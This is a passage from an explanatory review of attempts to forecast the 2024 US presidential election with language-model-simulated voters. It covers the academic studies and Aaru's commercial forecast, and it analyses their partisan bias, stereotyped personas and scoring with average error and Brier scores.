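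$$\text{BM} = \frac{\sum_s E(s)\,[P(s)-R(s)]}{\sum_s E(s)}$$

A negative bias means the simulation favored Democrats. Suppose a simulation underestimates the Republican by 4 points in a state with 20 electoral votes and overestimates the Republican by 8 points in a state with 10. The weighted absolute error is (80 + 80)/30, or 5.3 points, but the bias is zero.

Both formulas exclude personas with no preference. If a model gave "no preference" for most moderates, the reported share would cover only the remaining personas.

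### Results for 2024

GPT-4o ran with the third prompt on all 50 states. The comparison between models covers 11 competitive states: the seven swing states plus Florida, Minnesota, New Hampshire and Texas.

| Model | Prompt | Average error (points) | Bias toward Democrats (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | First | 21.35 | 21.35 |
| GPT-4o | Second | 25.96 | 25.96 |
| GPT-4o | Third | 3.49 | 2.95 |
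| Llama 3.1 70B | First | 19.97 | 19.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Second | 10.23 | 10.23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Third | 6.88 | 5.44 |
| Qwen 72B | Third | 10.66 | 9.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Third | 14.57 | 14.57 |

A bias of 21 points would give Trump 29 percent in an evenly divided state. With the first two prompts, GPT-4o and Llama each had a bias equal to their average error, which means they erred in the Democrats' favor in all 11 states. The same was true of DeepSeek-V3 with the third prompt.

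The same campaign information increased GPT-4o's bias by 4.6 points and reduced Llama's by 9.7 points. But in a simulation of the 2020 election in 21 states, adding campaign information reduced GPT-4o's bias toward Democrats from 22.8 points to 15.0. It therefore seems hard to predict whether adding campaign information will reduce a model's bias.

The evidence for the ideology step is stronger. The step reduced the error for GPT-4o in both elections and for Llama in the one election where the researchers tested it. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek with only the third prompt, so we don't know whether the step helped those models.

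GPT-4o had the lowest average error of any model, 3.49 points, but that was too large for a race this close. It gave Trump 47.9 percent in Pennsylvania, 48.9 in Michigan, 44.4 in Georgia and 34.8 in Nevada, all of which he won. The paper's text gives no figure for North Carolina, but the averages imply that Trump had about 46 percent there. GPT-4o therefore named the right winner in only two of the seven swing states, Arizona and Wisconsin. It also gave Harris a narrow lead in Alaska, which Trump won by 14 points in the two-party vote. Adding the six states it wrongly gave Harris to her actual total would give her 301 electoral votes.

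### The right total from the wrong voters

Yu and colleagues compared the voters in GPT-4o's 2020 simulation with real voters in a Pew Research Center study of that election. Even with the third prompt, simulated men preferred Trump by 47.6 points, compared with 2 points among real men. The simulation also exaggerated the differences by race, age and education, but it usually got their direction right.

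GPT-4o's overall bias in that simulation was only 0.34 points, so large errors in other groups must have offset the error for men. The numbers in this table are invented, except for the simulated figure for men, which matches a lead of about 48 points.

| Group | Share of voters | Actual Republican share | Simulated Republican share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50% | 51% | 74% | +23 |
| Women | 50% | 45% | 22% | −23 |
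| All voters | 100% | 48% | 48% | 0 |

The vote total is exactly right, but about a quarter of the simulated voters choose the wrong candidate. A campaign that used them to decide how to appeal to women would be badly misled.

The error in the total is the average of the group errors, weighted by each group's share of the vote. Errors by gender cancel almost everywhere because men make up about half of every state. Errors by education or race cancel less reliably because the shares of these groups vary more from state to state. Suppose a model is 20 points too Republican for people without a degree and 20 points too Democratic for graduates. The errors cancel in a state where half the voters have degrees. The total is 6 points too Republican where 35 percent have degrees and 6 points too Democratic where 65 percent do.

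GPT-4o may have missed Nevada's result by 17 points partly because it exaggerated Hispanic voters' support for Democrats. Nevada has a large Hispanic population, so this error would have a much bigger effect there than in Wisconsin, where the model overestimated Trump. The paper doesn't break down the Nevada result, so this explanation is a guess.

The two-step prompt may also have replaced one stereotype with another. The researchers used logistic regression to measure how well a seven-point ideology scale predicted the vote. The pseudo-R², which is 0 if ideology doesn't help predict the vote and 1 if it predicts the vote perfectly, was 0.44 for the ANES respondents, 0.75 for GPT-4o's simulated 2024 voters and 0.91 for its 2020 voters.

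A regression coefficient $\beta$ means that one step toward the conservative end of the scale multiplies the odds of a Republican vote by $e^{\beta}$. The coefficient was 1.53 in the survey and 4.95 in the 2024 simulation, so each step multiplied the odds by about 4.6 among real people and by about 141 among simulated ones. If people at some point on the scale split evenly, 82 percent of real people one step more conservative would vote Republican, compared with over 99 percent of simulated ones.

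For Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, ideology predicted the vote so perfectly that the regression failed. The ideology label from the first step of the prompt therefore all but determined the vote in the second. DeepSeek's 14.57-point bias would have to come from labeling too many personas liberal, or from assigning too many of those in the middle to Harris.

This kind of simulation leaves out people on whom real elections depend heavily, such as conservatives who vote Democratic. It can still produce a good total if it has the right number of liberals and conservatives. But it would be bad at predicting how a new candidate or a scandal would change votes, since almost none of its simulated voters could plausibly switch.

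### Was the result a real forecast?

Yu and colleagues state that they ran GPT-4o with the third prompt on all 50 states before the vote. According to the companion paper, they had chosen that prompt because it did best on data from 2016 and 2020. If so, they did not choose it by trying prompts until one matched the 2024 result.

The choice of prompt depended on the 2020 result, so the chosen prompt may simply have been the one that best helped GPT-4o recall that result. The 2024 test is therefore the important one, although most states voted similarly in both years.

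GPT-4o's training data ends in 2023, so it cannot include the 2024 result. Whether DeepSeek-V3's training data includes it is less clear, because Yu and colleagues give no cutoff date. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, so they must have run its simulation after the vote. There is little sign that having the result in the training data improved the predictions, since DeepSeek-V3 had the largest error of the four models with the third prompt and favored the losing candidate in every state.

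### ElectionSim's two sets of results

*ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) based its simulated voters on real Twitter accounts. The dataset covered about a million English-language users, with 30 posts from 2020 for each. Small models predicted each user's gender, age, race, ideology and party from the posts. The language model then answered survey questions as each user, given these labels and, in the fullest version, the posts.

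Twitter users are not typical voters, so the researchers sampled them to match each state's electorate. They took the figures for gender, age and race from census data on the 2022 election, and those for ideology and party from the 2020 ANES. They combined the figures by iterative proportional fitting, which adjusts a table of groups to match one set of totals at a time.

For example, suppose a sample contains 30 Republicans and 70 Democrats, but half of each state's voters are Republican and half are men. The method first multiplies the Republicans by 50/30 and the Democrats by 50/70. If men are more Republican than women in the sample, this leaves too many men, so the method scales the men down and the women up. This slightly changes the party totals, so the method repeats both steps until the changes are small. In ElectionSim, 888 of the 918 totals came within 5 percent of their targets.

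This matching mattered far more than the posts did. In a test on 15 battleground states in 2020, GPT-4o-mini missed the vote share by an average of 32.3 points with randomly chosen users, 5.2 points with matched users and 5.6 points when it also saw their posts. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from knowing how many Democrats and Republicans each state has. It would be useful to compare the model with a simple rule that every simulated Democrat votes Democratic and every simulated Republican votes Republican.

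Zhang and colleagues also tested how well models predicted individual people's answers, which Yu and colleagues had not reported. They gave the models 12 facts about each of 1,000 ANES respondents, including party and ideology. GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted about 80 percent of the respondents' answers to six voting-related questions, and about 75 percent when it wasn't told their party.

For 2024, the researchers kept the 2020 mix of parties and ideologies, assuming it would not change much in four years. That ruled out any shift toward the Republicans in the makeup of the electorate. The 2020 ANES respondents were also more Democratic than the country. Trump had 41 percent of the two-party vote among them, compared with about 48 percent in the actual election. If the researchers used those respondents without reweighting them, their simulated electorate was too Democratic, apart from any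 bias in the models.

The text of the October 2024 paper reports Harris ahead in 8 of the 15 battleground states and concludes that she had an advantage. Its table of state results shows her ahead in only 7. The difference is Wisconsin, where the table gives Trump 54.4 percent.

ElectionSim appears to have been run at least twice. Duan, Lin and colleagues later published an archived run in *General Decision Models* (2026), which has Harris ahead in 8 battlegrounds, including Wisconsin with 51.0 percent. Yu and colleagues must have used the table from this run, because its state shares reproduce their figures for ElectionSim, an average error of 4.70 points and a bias of 1.26 points toward Republicans.

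The discrepancy over Wisconsin's 10 electoral votes would change the national winner if every state outside the 15 went to its actual winner. Trump would win by 272 to 266 with the table's calls, and Harris would win by 276 to 262 with the archived run's. The table has 12 of the 15 states correct, and the archived run has 11.

The Republican bias that Yu and colleagues calculated for ElectionSim also depends on how the states are weighted. The table overestimates Trump by 6.2 points in Texas, which has 40 electoral votes. Without Texas, the bias would slightly favor Harris. If all 15 battlegrounds are counted equally, the average error is about 1.5 points in her favor.

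### Cheaper simulations and the 2026 rerun

Having a model write hundreds of thousands of votes takes a lot of computing power. Simulating groups instead of individual voters can reduce it. *GA-S³* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 3 8B to divide a population into progressively narrower groups, each with its own emotions, attitudes and memory. A single simulated agent then acts for everyone in a group, for example by deciding how many of 10,000 students will share a news story.

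Their benchmark has 30 online events from 2024. The system's predictions of online traffic were off by an average of 16.5 percent, compared with about 69 percent for two earlier systems. Views and likes are very different from votes, so this is weak evidence about elections. Grouping people by similar behavior could also worsen the exaggeration that Yu and colleagues found, unless the groups are narrow enough to separate voters who seem similar but disagree.

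Another way is to use a "decision model", which reads a description and a list of options and returns a probability for each option in one step, without writing any text. In October 2026, Duan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with ElectionSim's, reran the 2024 simulation with an early version of one such model, SII-Decision-27B. They built it from Qwen3.8-27B by training the model to immediately give the probabilities it would otherwise reach after reasoning.

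The researchers simulated about 330,000 voters, one for every 1,000 residents. For each voter, the model gave the probability of choosing Harris twice, once with each candidate listed first. Harris's predicted vote share in a state was the average across its voters. The archived run covered nearly the same number of voters in each state, but GPT-4o-mini wrote out each vote instead of giving a probability.

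| All 50 states and D.C. | GPT-4o-mini, archived run | SII-Decision-27B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| States called correctly | 46 of 51 | 47 of 51 |
| Battlegrounds called correctly | 11 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Average error (points) | 3.06 | 6.52 |
| Bias toward Harris (points) | 2.31 | 3.73 |

The newer model called one more state correctly but was about twice as far off on vote shares. Copying the 2020 map would have called 45 of 51 correctly, so neither count is impressive. GPT-4o-mini's predicted state winners would have given Harris the presidency with 271 electoral votes. SII-Decision-27B wrongly gave her Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wyoming, which would have produced a tie at 269.

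A simulation can call a state correctly while estimating the vote share poorly, because the call depends only on which side of 50 percent the share falls. Suppose 70 percent of a state's voters each have a 35 percent chance of choosing Harris, and the rest have a 65 percent chance. Her expected share is 44 percent. If an overconfident model changes those chances to 10 and 90 percent, her share falls to 34 percent. The model still correctly predicts that Trump wins the state, but its estimate of Harris's share is 10 points too low.

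Duan and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in Jev, a commercial decision model. In a test with tickets drawn from a bag, Jev always picked the most common label but gave it an average probability of 89 percent when the true figure was 36 percent. SII-Decision-27B was better calibrated than Jev on the paper's general benchmark, so overconfidence may explain less of its error.

Its worst results were in small states. It gave Harris 60.3 percent in Wyoming, where she got 26.5, and 12.6 percent in Alaska, where she got 43.2. The researchers note that these states had few simulated voters, but random sampling doesn't explain the 34-point error in Wyoming, where 578 simulated voters kept the standard error to about 2 points.

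A more likely cause is the survey used to build the sample. If the 8,280 ANES respondents were spread across the country in proportion to population, only about 14 lived in Wyoming. A few unusual respondents could then have given the simulated state the wrong mix of parties. The choice of model must matter too, since GPT-4o-mini missed Wyoming by only 8 points. It may have relied more on its general knowledge that Wyoming is Republican.

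Qwen3.8-27B came out in 2026 and its training data almost certainly included the 2024 result, so the rerun was not a forecast. But the model clearly wasn't just reproducing that result, since it gave Harris 60 percent of the vote in Wyoming.

Two preliminary runs with Jev also overestimated Harris's support. In the run that used only demographic labels, part of the error came from liberal Republicans, who switched to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats switched to Trump. The model therefore seems to have given ideology more weight when predicting defections from the Republican Party than from the Democratic Party.

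The next table compares Harris's two-party share in the seven swing states across the four simulations. Yu and colleagues' figures come from GPT-4o with the third prompt.

| State | Actual | Yu and colleagues | ElectionSim, published table | ElectionSim, archived run | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 47.2 | 48.9 | 39.3 | 46.6 | 41.4 |
| Georgia | 48.9 | 55.6 | 45.2 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
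| Michigan | 49.2 | 51.1 | 53.2 | 53.4 | 54.7 |
| Nevada | 48.4 | 65.2 | 61.6 | 53.3 | 61.5 |
| North Carolina | 48.3 | about 54 (implied) | 47.3 | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| Pennsylvania | 49.1 | 52.2 | 53.2 | 50.8 | 53.4 |
| Wisconsin | 49.6 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
| Correct winners | | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Average error | | 5.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 |

All four simulations gave Michigan, Nevada and Pennsylvania to Harris. The archived run had by far the smallest average error but called fewer states correctly than the published table or the rerun. Predicting 50 percent in every swing state would have given an average error of 1.3 points, lower than that of any of the four simulations.

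## Simulated voters described by a language model

The simulated voters in the previous section got most of their traits from census counts, surveys or real accounts. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the voters' descriptions as well as cast their votes. The more of the description the model wrote, the further the vote moved toward the Democrat. With the most detailed descriptions, Harris won every state in the simulation, including Wyoming, where she actually got about a quarter of the vote.

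Letting a model fill in the details is practical because census tables don't cover religion or personality, and surveys that do are expensive and raise privacy problems. A model can invent the missing traits at almost no cost.

### Four levels of description

The table follows one invented person, Carol, through the four levels.

| Level | Source of the new details | Carol |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Census distributions of race, age and sex | White woman, 52, Ohio |
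| Objective | A model picks from fixed options for income, education, marital status and so on | Married, some college, household income of $60,000, speaks English at home |
| Subjective | A model fills in personality scores, religion and political views, mostly in its own words | Very agreeable, Methodist, "moderate, cares about schools and health care" |
| Descriptive | A model writes a free-form life story | Grew up near Dayton, runs a reading program at the library, loves how diverse her town has become, worries that her neighbors can't afford their medicine |

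The life story doesn't mention a candidate, but most readers would guess that Carol votes for Harris. The model had to pick some detail and picked the library program, though nothing in the first row makes that more likely than, say, a long feud with the county over a zoning fine.

Li and colleagues created 1,000 personas per state at each level, ran the simulations on six open-weight models, and released about a million personas. Li and Yao (2026) later reused some of these personas in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*. They report that the collection covers the 48 mainland states and that Llama 3.1 70B wrote the added traits, with instructions to stay "reasonable and succinct" at the subjective level.

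### How far the vote moved

A sample of 1,000 voters has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance can't explain a Harris win in Wyoming. Trump won 30 of the 48 mainland states, so an all-Democratic map gets only 18 right, compared with an average of 24 for coin flips.

The leftward movement also appeared when Li and colleagues repeated the simulation for 2016 and 2020, even though the models' training data almost certainly included the results of both elections. This makes explanations specific to 2024, such as a lack of training data about Harris's campaign, less plausible.

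A lean in the final vote could come from the model that writes the descriptions or from the model that votes. To separate the two, the researchers had one model vote using personas written by another. The movement still appeared when the two models were different, although Yi-34B was an exception and leaned right.

Li and Yao provide an independent check by giving the Llama-written personas to GPT-4.1, a model from a different company with a training cutoff of June 2024. They tested nine states: Alabama, Texas, Wyoming, California, Maryland, Virginia, Nevada, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. With census traits alone, GPT-4.1 called eight states correctly, missing only Nevada. Copying the 2020 map would have given seven. With the objective personas, it called only five correctly, and the Democratic share was higher in all nine states than with census traits alone, so the four misses were almost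 certainly states that Trump won.

The objective level alone did this, which is a little surprising because it adds only facts such as income and education. The model may have given too many people college degrees, which would push the vote left because graduates lean Democratic. Comparing the education levels in the generated traits with census figures would test this.

Unlike the personas with richer descriptions, the census-only personas happened to produce a good electoral map, but they too were unrealistic and voted like crude stereotypes. In California, 98.2 percent of them voted for Harris and none for Trump, compared with actual shares of 58.7 and 38.5 percent. All the Black personas voted for Harris, and three quarters of the Native American ones voted for third parties.

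### The alignment score

Li and colleagues also needed a measure of how closely the simulated answers matched real ones, for general opinion surveys as well as elections. They used

$$A = 1 - W(P,Q)$$

where $P$ is the simulated distribution of answers, $Q$ is the real one and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between them. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting both how much probability has to move and how far. On a survey scale, moving someone from "agree" to "strongly agree" costs less than moving them to "strongly disagree".

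With two candidates placed one unit apart, the distance $W$ is the difference between the simulated and actual shares. Suppose a simulation gives Harris 72 percent in a state where she got 49. Then 23 of every 100 simulated voters would have to switch to match the result, so $W$ is 0.23 and the alignment score is 0.77.

A forecast that is off by 23 points gets a score of 0.77, which may sound respectable. Like the average errors in the previous section, the score doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low. A simulation that gave Harris 26 percent would also get 0.77.

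### Why realistic detail can reduce accuracy

A life story written from three census traits contains no new information about how any real person votes. Let $V$ be a person's real vote, $X$ the person's census traits and $D$ a description that a model writes from $X$ alone. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

$$I(V;D) \le I(V;X)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The description can be vivid, but it cannot reveal more about the vote than the traits already did. And those traits reveal fairly little. Li and Yao took 2,882 respondents to the 2024 ANES and tried to predict each person's vote from ten real traits, including education, income and sexual orientation. Logistic regression was right 64.8 percent of the time and GPT-4.1 61.0 percent. Always guessing Harris would have been right 53.2 percent of the time.

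Written detail could still help in total. If a model given only demographics makes everyone vote with the majority of their group, then varied descriptions might restore the minority. But this works only if the model writes the right mix of people. For someone with traits $x$, the chance of a Democratic vote is

$$P(\text{Dem}\mid x) = \sum_v P(\text{Dem}\mid v)\,P(v\mid x)$$

where $v$ stands for political views. The voting step supplies the first factor and the persona-writing step supplies the second. In this invented example for people with Carol's census traits, the voting step is perfect.

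| Views | Share of real people | Share of written personas | Chance of voting for Harris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 25% | 40% | 95% |
| Moderate | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| Conservative | 40% | 15% | 7% |
| Resulting Harris share | 46% | 64% | |

Harris gains 18 points before any simulated voter chooses a candidate. An unbiased voting model can't correct this, because it has no information about the missing conservatives.

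Li and colleagues scored the descriptions with TextBlob, which uses a dictionary to rate how positive and how subjective a text is. Both ratings rose with the level of detail, which suggests that the model was adding positive and subjective language. *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, by Prama, Dodds and Danforth, reports a similar pattern in a comparison of model-written personas with real people in Bangladesh. The average positivity score was 5.99 for the personas and 5.60 for the people.

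One plausible explanation is that language models tend to describe kind, curious, community-minded people, and that these qualities lead a voting model to predict a Democratic vote. The sentiment scores don't establish this, since many contented people vote Republican. Even if the explanation is right, the descriptions might be of liberals, or they might be politically neutral and the voting model might misclassify them. Rewriting the same life stories in a gloomier tone, without changing their politics, would show whether tone alone changes the predicted vote. Asking people to guess each persona's party would help show which model is at fault.

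Yu and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, since their totals became far more accurate when GPT-4o inferred each persona's ideology. But GPT-4o chose from a fixed scale with both parties' agendas in its prompt, and its predictions without the inferred ideology had a very large Democratic bias. Whether a trait supplied by a model improves or reduces accuracy probably depends on whether it brings the mix of liberals and conservatives closer to the true mix than what the model would otherwise assume.

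### Attempts to correct the descriptions

Few of the proposed corrections have been tested against election results. *SocioVerse* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests one, which replaces invented life stories with posts by real users of X. The researchers, largely the same team as ElectionSim's, matched the users to each state's electorate as they had in ElectionSim. The table gives the average error across 15 battleground states, in percentage points of vote share.

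| Model | Random users, no posts | Matched users, no posts | Matched users with posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 38.6 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 37.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

Matching again mattered far more than the posts, which removed only 0.2 to 1.3 points of error. GPT-4o-mini's first two figures are identical to ElectionSim's for 2020, so this is probably the same test, on an election whose result was in the models' training data. ElectionSim reported that posts slightly increased GPT-4o-mini's error, so the evidence that they help is mixed. The posts didn't cause anything like the leftward shift that the invented life stories caused, perhaps because matching had already fixed the numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

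*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) shows how much a correction can improve a simulation that starts out badly wrong. In the first version, moderates made up 48 percent of the electorate and voted for progressive candidates 97 percent of the time. Moderates alone therefore gave progressives almost 47 percent of the vote, so conservatives could hardly ever win. Across ten combinations of model and election, the full system had an average error of 7.1 points, compared with 36.8 for a plain prompt, but 7 points is still far too much for a close race. The problem was in how moderates voted, so the result is little evidence about repairing voter descriptions written by a model.

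Other methods try to fix the set of personas before anyone asks it a question. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, had Llama 3.3 70B summarize the posts of real bloggers and of Reddit and Twitter users, which produced more than 160,000 personas. Each persona took a personality test, and the researchers compared the answers with those of a million people. They gave each persona the weight

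$$w = \frac{\text{density of its answers among humans}}{\text{density of its answers among personas}}$$

If an anxious, disorganized pattern of answers is three times as common among humans as among personas, a persona with that pattern gets a weight of 3. The researchers kept the 70 percent of personas with the highest weights, then sampled most heavily from those whose answers were closest to the human ones. The method reduced bias on seven datasets of human responses, none of them about an election. It targets the shortage of gloomy people, but two populations can have the same personalities and very different politics. The million people came from 223 countries and regions, so they represent American voters poorly.

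*Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) instead starts by having a model write a life story without telling it whom to describe. The model then answers questions about the story, such as which party the person identifies with. A story that doesn't make this clear gets a probability for each party instead of one label. The researchers use these probabilities to assemble a pool of personas that resembles the real people they want to simulate. This avoids asking the model to portray a typical 52-year-old White woman from Ohio, and the matching can correct a shortage of Republicans as long as the model writes some convincing Republican life stories.

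People's real answers seem to be more useful than any of these descriptions. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) finds that personas built from unrelated data rarely beat a prompt that names a single attribute, partly because of errors in inferring who the person was. Personas built from people's earlier answers in the same domain became more accurate as the researchers included more of those answers.

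The most recent attempt, *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), also explains why life stories can look more successful than they are. It studied simulated answers to three U.S. surveys on political issues. Given demographics, party and ideology, models produced simulated people who were too consistent. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers as it does among humans, and the highest figure came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest commercial model tested. Adding life stories made the answers less partisan, but mostly by making them more random. In a test on one model with life stories and other common remedies, repeated answers from the same simulated person were only 33 to 59 percent as reliable as those from humans.

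Their alternative gives each persona a level of political engagement, a set of values and stable departures from its party's usual positions, drawn at random for each issue. For example, a draw of 0.5 in the conservative direction makes a persona that rarely follows politics "somewhat more conservative" than others in its party on that issue, but leaves a moderately engaged one "about the same". Highly engaged personas get no departures. The researchers then sharpen the answer probabilities, so that a 60–40 split becomes roughly 94–6 and the persona answers consistently. At equal reliability, this method reproduced the correlations between human opinions better than every other method in all six combinations of model and survey, though two samples of real people still resembled each other more closely.

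Bang and colleagues did not test vote choice, and the last step of their method would be poorly suited to a forecast. That step adjusts the simulated answers until the totals within each party match those of a real survey. The adjusted answers can still show how opinions on an issue such as taxes relate to other opinions, but a vote forecast would only reproduce the poll's total, including any error in it.

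## Aaru's election forecast from simulated voters

The best-known commercial forecast from simulated voters came from a startup called Aaru, with much less documentation than the academic ones. On November 4, 2024, the day before the election, Aaru gave the news site Semafor its odds for the seven swing states, which pointed to a narrow Harris win. Trump won all seven, including four where Aaru had favored Harris. In three of those four, the odds were so close to even that the misses are almost no evidence against the method, and the rest of the forecast is hardly evidence for it.

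### How Aaru simulated the electorate

Cam Fink and Ned Koh, both 19-year-old college dropouts, founded Aaru in 2024 with John Kessler, who was 15. According to *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election* (Chua, 2024), Aaru used census and other demographic data to create at least a thousand simulated voters in each swing state. Each "agent" had hundreds of personality traits. The company fed the agents news that similar people might read, asked how they would vote, and ran the simulation several times.

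The agents received news up to midnight on Sunday, November 3, so they could respond to events long after any training cutoff. Harvard's Ash Center had argued for this design, in which each simulated person sees the same media as real people from the same demographic. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that when a gunman shot Trump in July 2024, many agents immediately switched to Trump, and many switched back within hours as details about the gunman emerged. Only interviews with real voters could show whether people reacted the same way.

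The agents read election news, which is full of polls and forecasts. An agent that reads the news in early November will learn that the race is a toss-up, so near-even odds might come more from reported polls than from the simulated voters. Rerunning the simulation without articles about polls would help separate the two.

Aaru has not named the language models behind the 2024 forecast or explained how it chose each agent's news and decided which agents would vote. It is also unclear how many of the agents' personality traits came from data and how many a model invented. This matters because invented traits moved the vote toward Democrats in Li and colleagues' simulations. Koh did not disclose the system's architecture or how it reduces partisan bias when interviewed for *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026).

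Aaru also hasn't explained how it turned repeated runs into probabilities. The simplest way would be to count the runs each candidate won, but then the probability would depend on the number of agents. For example, if each agent had a 51 percent chance of choosing Trump and each run drew new agents, using more agents would raise Trump's probability of winning.

| Agents per run | Share of runs that Trump wins |
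|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 5,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The voters are the same in every row. If Aaru used this method, its 73.3 percent for Trump in Arizona would mostly depend on how many agents it ran, unless it separately allowed for the model being wrong.

### Scoring the seven states

Counting correct calls is a poor way to score odds like Aaru's, because it treats a 50.9 percent chance the same as a 99 percent chance. The Brier score takes the size of the probability into account. Over several contests, it is the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

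$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast chance of an event, such as a Trump win in state $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. If a candidate's true chance of winning is 60 percent, a forecast of 60 percent has an expected score of 0.24, and a forecast of 90 percent has one of 0.33.

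| State | Aaru's favorite | Chance of a Trump win | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump, 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.071 |
| North Carolina | Trump, 62.1% | 62.1% | 0.144 |
| Georgia | Trump, 61.8% | 61.8% | 0.146 |
| Wisconsin | Harris, 50.9% | 49.1% | 0.259 |
| Pennsylvania | Harris, 52.4% | 47.6% | 0.275 |
| Nevada | Harris, 53.4% | 46.6% | 0.285 |
| Michigan | Harris, 63.3% | 36.7% | 0.401 |
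| Average | | | 0.226 |

Aaru named the right winner in only three of seven states, but its score of about 0.226 is slightly better than a coin flip's. The whole advantage comes from Arizona, because the average score for the other six states is 0.252, marginally worse than a coin flip's.

Aaru also gave odds for three Senate races: 92.5 percent for the Republican Tim Sheehy in Montana, 93.6 percent for the Republican Deb Fischer in Nebraska and 54.2 percent for the Democrat Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Sheehy and Fischer won, and Brown lost. Including these races improves the average Brier score to 0.188, mostly because Montana and Nebraska were easier to predict. Average scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who cover the same contests.

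### "A coin flip is a coin flip"

The day after the election, Fink defended the forecast in Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024). He argued that "a coin flip is a coin flip" and that 53–47 is not significantly different from 48–52.

This defense works well for the odds in Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Nevada. In Wisconsin, for example, Aaru gave Harris a 50.9 percent chance and Trump 49.1 percent, so a Trump win there would not be surprising. The defense doesn't cover Michigan, where Aaru favored Harris by nearly two to one, although one loss at those odds is still unremarkable. If all seven probabilities were exactly right, Aaru could expect about 4.2 correct calls and a Brier score of 0.235. It got three correct calls and a score of 0.226.

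The national forecast was even closer to 50 percent. *AI polls are fake polls*, an article in the forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin, reports that Aaru gave Harris a 50.5 percent chance of winning on November 2. Silver's own model gave her 48.2 percent that day. The squared gap between forecast and outcome was 0.255 for Aaru and 0.232 for Silver, compared with 0.90 for Bradshaw and colleagues, who gave Harris a 95 percent chance. Aaru avoided that kind of overconfidence, as would any forecast near 50 percent.

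By the coin-flip defense, Aaru couldn't have taken credit if Harris had won Wisconsin, Pennsylvania and Nevada, because those results would have been equally poor evidence that the simulation worked. Yet Fink told Semafor that Aaru's polling was "still more accurate" than traditional polling. A forecast of near-even odds in one election can't establish that.

### Seven states in one election

The seven state results are also weaker evidence than they appear, because the states tend to swing in the same direction. The same result can count for or against Aaru, depending on how strongly the states' outcomes are correlated.

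| How the states are linked | Chance of a Trump sweep on Aaru's odds | Chance on coin-flip odds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| One national error moves them all | 36.7% | 50% |

In the first row, the sweep is about 1.4 times as likely on Aaru's odds as on coin-flip odds, which slightly favors Aaru. In the second, Trump sweeps whenever he wins Michigan, his weakest state in the forecast, and the result slightly favors the coin-flip odds. The real situation is somewhere between the two rows, and one election isn't enough to tell exactly where.

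If odds like Aaru's were exactly right, their score would beat a coin flip's by only about 0.015 per contest on average, while the difference in a single contest typically varies by about 0.11. It would take more than 200 independent contests for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error, which is barely enough to distinguish the odds from a coin flip. Comparing forecast vote shares with the results would expose a bad method much sooner, since a forecast that misses the share by 10 points is clearly poor whichever candidate wins.

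In an earlier forecast, from mid-September 2024, Aaru projected that Harris would win the popular vote by 4.2 points, according to Albergotti. She lost it by 1.5, so the projection was off by 5.7 points. Opinion may have shifted in the seven weeks before the election, but an error of that size is harder to attribute to chance.

### What the margin of error leaves out

Fink also said that Aaru had done well because it was "within the margin of error". This seems to confuse probabilities with vote shares. A margin of error applies to vote shares and is about 3.1 points for a random sample of 1,000. If 53–47 and 48–52 are vote shares, they differ by 5 points for each candidate, which is outside that margin. If they are chances of winning, they are close, but the margin of error doesn't apply.

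Silver Bulletin calls the term meaningless for a sample of AI agents. That is a little too strong, since a margin of error can describe how much the result would change if Aaru drew new agents from the same model. It leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong about real voters. Let $m$ be the vote share that the simulation would give a candidate with an unlimited number of agents, $v$ the candidate's actual share and $n$ the number of agents. If the agents are drawn independently, the expected squared error is

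$$(m-v)^2 + \frac{m(1-m)}{n}$$

Adding agents reduces the sampling error but not the model's bias. If the model overestimates Harris's support by 3 points in a close state, the typical error is 3.4 points with 1,000 agents and 3.0 points with 100,000, and no number of agents will get it below 3. The margin of error falls from 3.1 points to 0.3, so the forecast looks ten times as precise even though its typical error has dropped by only 0.4 points. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) makes the same point about 500 or 50,000 simulated respondents, and this is one reason the poll-averaging site excludes synthetic polls.

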